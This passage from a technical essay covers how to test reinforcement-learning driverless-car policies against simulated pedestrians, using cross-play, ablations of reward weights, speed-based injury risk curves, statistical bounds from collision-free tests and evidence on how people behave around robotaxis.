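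Cross-play exposes such habits by testing each car with pedestrians from other sources. Three kinds are especially useful:

- Pedestrians who never wait. If collisions rise sharply, the car was relying on people to give way. Aryan and colleagues ran this test with their two learning cars.
- Pedestrians who don't see the car. The designer can delete the car from the pedestrian's observations, as if the person were looking at a phone. A car that fails here depends on people noticing it.
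- Pedestrians who learned elsewhere, either in another run of the same program or in another laboratory's simulator. Failures with them point to a private convention.

The pedestrian in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* is a good candidate for the last group. It learned among cars that don't yield to people, it notices only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, and it starts to move about a third of a second after deciding to. Unlike pedestrians that can only "go" or "wait", it can also run or step back. But it uses only marked crosswalks, so a designer would need another pedestrian to test jaywalking.

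Some collisions in these tests are unavoidable by the time the person steps out. With braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 8.1 metres per second needs about 5.5 metres to stop, while one travelling at 5.4 metres per second needs about 2.4. If somebody steps out 4 metres ahead, only the slower car can stop in time. The faster car's collision should still count against it, even if it braked as hard as it could, because it also controlled its approach speed. Testing several cars with the same set of pedestrians removes the need to decide which collisions to excuse, since those that no car could avoid count against all of them.

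If the pedestrians can choose where to look, the designer should also record where they look. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, turning the head carries no penalty. When the pedestrian had poor eyesight but could speed up freely, it rarely had to deal with the car and looked towards it less. With limits on walking, it watched the oncoming car much more. The pedestrian learned to pay attention because it needed to. A pedestrian trained with a car that always stops might never learn to look, and cross-play with a less reliable car would reveal this.

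### The same training with different weights

Cross-play can show that a car is dangerous, but not whether the blended reward caused the danger. To find out, the designer has to retrain the pedestrians and the car at several weights, including w = 0, without changing the separate rewards, any bonus for waiting, the map, the networks or the length of training. Each weight needs several training runs.

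The table below sketches what such an experiment should report. All its numbers are invented. The ranges cover ten training runs, and w = 12/13 gives each of the twelve pedestrians the same weight as the one car.

| w | Collisions per 1,000 crossings, co-trained pedestrians | Same, pedestrians who never wait | Average wait, co-trained | Crossings abandoned, co-trained | Car's journey, co-trained |
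|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 (8–17) | 15 (11–20) | 4 s | 3% | 24 s |
| 1/4 | 10 (6–15) | 15 (10–21) | 6 s | 5% | 23 s |
| 1/2 | 6 (3–10) | 14 (10–19) | 11 s | 14% | 20 s |
| 12/13 | 5 (2–9) | 9 (5–15) | 8 s | 9% | 27 s |
| 1/2 for the car, 0 for pedestrians | 7 (4–11) | 8 (5–12) | 3 s | 2% | 28 s |

In this made-up example, going from w = 0 to w = 1/2 halves the collisions because the pedestrians stay off the road. They wait almost three times as long, while the car's journeys get shorter and it is hardly any safer with pedestrians who never wait. A designer might still report this as a success. In the last row, collisions fall with both kinds of pedestrian and the car's journey gets longer, so here the car is taking more care.

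That row is worth including in a real experiment because a blend makes each agent's reward depend partly on the other's. Only the change to the car's reward protects pedestrians who meet the car after training but weren't trained with it.

The number of training runs determines how small an effect the experiment can detect. Suppose the collision rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With ten runs at each of two weights, the standard error of the difference is

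3 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.3 points

and the 95% margin is about 2.8 points. Halving the margin takes roughly forty runs per weight. With five weights and five outcomes, something will probably look impressive by chance, so the designer should choose the main comparison before seeing the results.

### Weighing collisions by speed

Recording the speed at impact lets the designer estimate injuries instead of only counting collisions.

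Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, supply the formulas for this. They analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over. Severe crashes were overrepresented in their data, so they reweighted the cases to match national figures. For an average person and an average vehicle, the chance of a serious or fatal injury is

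1 / (1 + e^−x), with x = −0.460 + 0.091 × (speed in km/h − 42.79)

Aryan and colleagues' car averaged about 5.4 metres per second (19.4 km/h) close to crosswalk users and 8.1 (29.2 km/h) close to jaywalkers. If it hit people at those speeds, x would be −2.58 and −1.70, respectively. The table gives the resulting risks, along with the risks of moderate injury and death from the matching formulas.

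| Injury | Impact at 5.4 m/s | Impact at 8.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse | 22% | 39% |
| Serious or worse | 7% | 15% |
| Fatal | 0.2% | 0.7% |

A moderate injury here could be a concussion or a simple fracture, and a serious one could be a broken bone that comes through the skin. These examples come from *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary by IIHS, the insurers' research institute where Monfort and Mueller work. IIHS adds that engineers often call an impact speed "safe" if the risk of serious injury is at most 10%. The risk reaches 10% at about 24 km/h, or 6.7 metres per second, which is between the two speeds in the table.

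The weighting can reverse a ranking. A car that hits ten people at 8.1 metres per second would seriously injure 1.5 of them on average. One that hits fifteen people at 5.4 metres per second would seriously injure about one, despite having 50% more collisions.

These are illustrations, not injury estimates for Aryan and colleagues' car. The speeds are averages, and the car may have been going faster or slower when it hit someone. The formulas apply only to frontal impacts, but a simulated pedestrian can also walk into the side of the car. The crash data come from cases serious enough to investigate, so the real risk at low speeds may be somewhat lower.

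The formula for serious injuries also accounts for age, adding 0.029 to x for each year above 42, so a 75-year-old hit at 5.4 metres per second has a 16% risk, slightly higher than the average person's risk at 8.1. Bonnet height makes little difference at these speeds but a lot at higher ones. At 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury is 52% with a typical car and 91% with a typical pickup truck.

The curve excludes children because their height changes where the vehicle strikes them. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a driverless Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica in January 2026 as the child crossed between intersections in a school zone. A designer who tests only with simulated adults has no estimate of the injuries in such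 a collision.

### What zero collisions can prove

The standard-error formula used earlier for collision rates breaks down when a test has no collisions. It gives an error of exactly zero, as if the test had proved that the car never hits anyone. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making the result surprising. If a car hits someone in a share p of independent episodes, the chance of 1,000 episodes with no collision is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

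p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

At 95% confidence, 1,000 episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as one in about 330 episodes, or 0.30%. For other collision-free tests, the upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of episodes. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* uses Wilson intervals, which also work when the observed rate is near zero. For the same 1,000 episodes, the Wilson upper limit is 0.38%, slightly higher because the method splits the 5% error probability between the two ends of the interval.

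Crosato and colleagues write that changing the social value angle alters driving style "without affecting pedestrian safety". Their cars had no collisions in sets of 1,000 episodes, but these tests are too short to establish that claim. A car that hits a pedestrian in one of every 1,000 episodes on average has a 37% chance of completing a set without a collision, and a car that hits one in every 10,000 has a 90% chance. About a third of the time, neither car would have a collision and they would look equally safe, although one is ten times as dangerous. The time gaps described earlier are more informative because near misses are much more common than collisions.

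Showing that a car hits fewer than one person in a million encounters takes about three million episodes without a collision. At the speed Aryan and colleagues report for training, a simulator would run three million full-length episodes in about 45 minutes. But the episodes have to be independent, and running the same 100 starting positions 30,000 times each gives much less information than running three million different ones. The bound also covers only the kinds of pedestrian in the simulator, so if none of them ever drops a bag and turns back, the test doesn't measure the risk to people who do.

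### Comparing simulated pedestrians with people

A clean test still needs realistic pedestrians. One way to make them more realistic is to model them as seeking rewards with limited perception. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*. Their simulated pedestrian receives a reward of 20 for crossing safely, a penalty of 20 for a collision and a tiny penalty for time. It judges the car's position from a viewing angle with a random error, so its estimates get worse with distance. In some versions, it also loses reward for stepping out when the car seems to be growing quickly in its view.

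The researchers compared the model with 20 people in virtual reality, who pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Each person saw 14 different approaches. The model reproduced four patterns that this and earlier experiments had found:

- People cross more readily when the car is more seconds away.
- If two cars are the same number of seconds away, people cross more readily in front of the faster one, which is further off.
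- If a nearby car is braking for them, people set off sooner when it approached slowly.
- They also set off sooner when it stops further back.

The second pattern is the worrying one, because people were somewhat more willing to step in front of the car that was more likely to seriously injure them. The cars in the experiment approached at 25 or 50 km/h, and by Monfort and Mueller's formula, the chance of serious injury is 11% at the lower speed and 55% at the higher. The difference in how many people crossed wasn't quite statistically significant in this small sample, but other experiments have found the same tendency. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues argue that it may be a sensible adaptation to poor eyesight rather than a mistake. A simulated pedestrian with perfect vision could lack this tendency, and a bonus for waiting near fast cars, like the one in Aryan and colleagues' design, rewards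 the opposite behavior. A car trained with such pedestrians would encounter too few who misjudge fast traffic.

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* extends the list to ten patterns, including impatience after a long wait and retreating to the kerb halfway. Its pedestrian reproduced all ten, although for most of them the researchers checked only the direction of the effect. It also had a collision in 7.5% of episodes. That is far lower than the 23.3% for the default pedestrian in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, but still far higher than the rate for real pedestrians. A model can therefore reproduce every pattern tested and still be badly wrong about how often people get hit.

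Comparing paths is a more demanding test. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of the Leeds zebra crossing, the full model's positions were off by an average of 5.4 metres at the end of an encounter, compared with 11.5 metres for a network trained to copy the recorded movements. This supports learning from rewards when there are few recordings, since a copying network usually needs many more than 34. But the researchers tuned eight numbers describing people's eyesight and movement on the same 34 encounters they used for the comparison. They tuned all eight for the full model and none for the simplest version, which probably makes the full model look better than it is. Testing both versions on a different crossing would show how large this effect is.

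### How people act around driverless cars

None of these human data involve a driverless car that responds to the person. The drivers in Leeds were human, and the virtual cars ignored the participants. The experimenters also deliberately kept repetitions low so that people wouldn't adapt. That makes the data cleaner, but a designer needs to see how people adapt to test Millard-Ball's prediction that pedestrians will learn to step out in front of cars that always stop. Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis, in *A Literature Review on Techniques for Describing and Modelling the Interaction*, add that recordings of real automated vehicles are scarce and that few studies cover people who cross at unexpected places.

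The limited evidence so far doesn't support a general rise in boldness. In a survey, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025), pedestrians mostly described themselves as more cautious around automated vehicles than around human drivers. They were bolder in one scenario, possibly because they expected automated vehicles to follow the rules more strictly. This would be Millard-Ball's mechanism, but questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what people do at the kerb.

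Driverless cars don't always stop, either. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes a test by Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post*, who tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and in one week recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that didn't stop. Waymo explained that its software predicts whether a pedestrian will cross. One journalist's crossings can't establish how often this happens, but they show that pedestrians can't safely assume a car will stop. The Waymo cars' behavior also resembles that of the simulated cars that cut off cautious people and stopped for reckless ones. If pedestrians notice that hesitating makes a car drive on, they have a reason to become more assertive, even though the car doesn't always yield.

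Experience could therefore change people's behavior in either direction, and experiments so far are too small or too short to settle which. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), 20 people, 16 of them men and with an average age of 28, crossed in front of an automated vehicle in Japan over three sunny days. In *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth brought 21 people back for three sessions on a controlled site, but somebody who lives on a robotaxi route may meet hundreds of these cars in a few months. Small details of the street can matter too. In *Over time and under pressure*, a virtual-reality study with repeated sessions, 30 pedestrians crossed more cautiously when the automated vehicle was coming downhill, a situation missing from most simulated towns because they are flat.

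Until longer field studies exist, a designer can test for adaptation in simulation. After training, the designer fixes the car's policy and lets the pedestrians keep learning. If they start to accept smaller gaps or stop looking, they are learning to depend on the car. The designer can then move the same pedestrians to a street with cars that brake late or not at all and count the collisions, which would not appear in the first car's record.
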